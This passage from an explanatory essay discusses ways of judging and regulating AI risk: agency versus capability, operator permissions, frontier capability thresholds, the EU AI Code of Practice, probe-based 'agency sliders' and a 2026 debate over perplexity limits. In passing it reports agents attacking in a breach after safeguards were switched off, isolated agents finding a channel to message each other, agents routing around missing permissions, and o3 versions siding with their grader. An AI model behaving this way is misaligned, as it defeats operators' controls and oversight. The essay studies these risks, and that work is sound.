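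Judging risk by agency first also requires knowing whether a system has goals and what they are, which is hard to check. Two systems with different goals can behave identically for years, and so can a system with no goals and one that is waiting to act on its goals. Projects such as Scientist AI try to avoid this problem by training a system in a way that leaves it without goals, but nobody has yet built such a system at full scale.

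### Who chooses the permissions

A model can't delete a company's database unless somebody has connected it to the database. Some people therefore think we should judge a model together with its tools, its users and the company that runs it. Chai and Railton suspect that the greatest threat for now comes from how people design, train, use and misuse AI agents. They also want to test how people and machines work together, and point out that we require drivers to pass a test but let anyone operate a highly capable agent.

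Bariach wants attention on what the machines do, but accepts that talk of their agency can obscure the human decisions behind their actions. In the Hugging Face breach, "the agents attacked" is true, but it leaves out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and set tasks that were probably impossible.

This approach is practical because a company can immediately remove a tool or add an approval step without knowing whether its model has desires. The law already regulates other agents this way. Chai and Railton note that a corporation can own property, break the law and pay a fine without a court having to establish that it has a unified mind or moral feelings.

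Carlsmith's distinction between full and practical alignment helps show what permissions can achieve. A fully aligned system's objectives wouldn't cause it to misbehave on any physically possible input, while a practically aligned system's objectives don't cause it to misbehave on the inputs it actually receives. An operator can sometimes achieve practical alignment by controlling the inputs. For example, if an agent would steal only when it saw a bank password, the operator could keep passwords away from it. Carlsmith says practical alignment is what ultimately matters, but he would still consider it a red flag if a system would seize power in some circumstances.

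Operators would get little reassurance from an agent that is safe only as long as nobody makes a mistake with passwords. Agents also find routes that their operators didn't plan. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they found a place to leave each other messages. Bariach mentions a website, rentahuman.ai, where AI agents can hire people to run errands. An agent with a payment method and access to that site has affordances that nobody listed when setting it up. Permissions work well against errors and against agents that respect them, but less well against an agent that treats a missing permission as an obstacle to get around. Anyone using the whole-system approach therefore also has to assess propensity.

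### What the rules measure

Companies' safety rules are mostly based on capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers publish frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

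To test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without. If, hypothetically, 10% of the novices succeeded alone and 25% succeeded with the model, the model would have added 15 percentage points to the success rate. This measures fairly directly how much the model could help a malicious person make a weapon, but not what the model does when nobody is asking for one.

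Such frameworks contain if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain thing. Open Philanthropy notes that people with very different expectations about AI progress can accept these commitments, because the protections aren't required until a model has the capability. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

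European rules consider more than capability. *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act links large-scale risks to a model's capabilities and reach, as well as to misuse, reliability, autonomy and access to tools. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to comply with the Act. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups that produced the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also assess a model's propensities and affordances, in addition to its capabilities.

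The law firm BCLP cites examples from the code's appendix, where the capabilities include carrying out cyberattacks and evading human oversight. The propensities include "lawlessness", unreliable performance, discriminatory bias and misalignment with what people intend. Together, these cover all three paths to harm. A tendency to invent facts, which CSET also mentions, is mainly relevant to errors, and lawlessness to actions nobody asked for.

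A long list is hard to apply. A developer can count how many novices complete a simulated attack, but it is much less clear how to score a model for lawlessness, or how many sessions without lawless behaviour would be enough. The code is also voluntary. Developers may show that they meet the Act's requirements in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission planned to begin enforcing those requirements in August 2026.

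A proposal from September 2025 would regulate agency directly. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, complain that most tests of AI agents mix agency with intelligence. They propose to measure three things instead:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, whatever each task requires. A flight agent with high rigidity might favour direct flights even for a customer who only wants the cheapest.
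- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking. The agent might guess that the customer has one suitcase.
- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail, by changing its strategy.

They would measure these inside the network. A probe is a simple program that learns to read a property from a network's activity. Earlier researchers had used probes to find what a chatbot's network represented about a user's age or education, and then to change it. Boddy and Joseph want to build similar "agency sliders", which would work by the rule

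h ← h + αv.

Here h is the network's activity at some layer, v is the direction of change associated with a trait such as greater persistence, and α is how strongly to push the activity in that direction. A second probe would measure the result, and software would adjust α until the measurement matched the slider. Regulators could then require tests before release, set stricter limits on agency for sensitive uses, and ban systems above a ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with high scores.

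The proposal has the advantage of looking inside the model, where an agent may find it harder to deceive its testers. But Boddy and Joseph haven't built the sliders, and they say the approach still needs testing. A probe might respond to text about persistence rather than persistence itself. Agency may also be less independent of capability than they hope. If Soares is right that long tasks require a system to keep returning to its target, turning down persistence will make an agent worse at them, and customers will want to turn it up again. A regulator also couldn't infer much about misuse from a low score, since a chatbot with no persistence can still answer one dangerous question.

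### A limit on how far AI exceeds people

*People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

The essay's argument doesn't depend on AI having bad goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A government might adopt an AI's economic plan because the last ten worked, even though no official could follow the reasoning. If the eleventh were wrong, nobody would know how to spot the mistake. This is a reason to worry about capability even if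 we are certain that a system has no wants of its own.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. Perplexity reflects how well a base model predicts text and equals e^loss, where the loss is the number that pretraining reduces. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures perplexity on private code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

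Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Another drop as large as the one from 0.99 to 0.76 would take more than ten years at the earlier rate and about eighteen months at the recent one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one good candidate for tracking progress. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if each limit holds until a company has met a definite condition. The first limit would hold until developers' monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, so capability would determine when developers stop, and evidence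 about behaviour would determine when they continue. But Downes has a point if the companies themselves decide whether they have met the condition, and The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. By his figures, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index Anthropic uses. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company isn't comparable with the same figure at another.

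Kaplan's most important objection is that companies facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns may be more dangerous. The experiments with o3 partly support this worry, since later versions from its reinforcement learning run sided more with their grader. A limit on how well a model predicts text could therefore encourage the kind of training most likely to give it goals. Kaplan also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies to examine both how well a model predicts code and what reinforcement learning has added to it.
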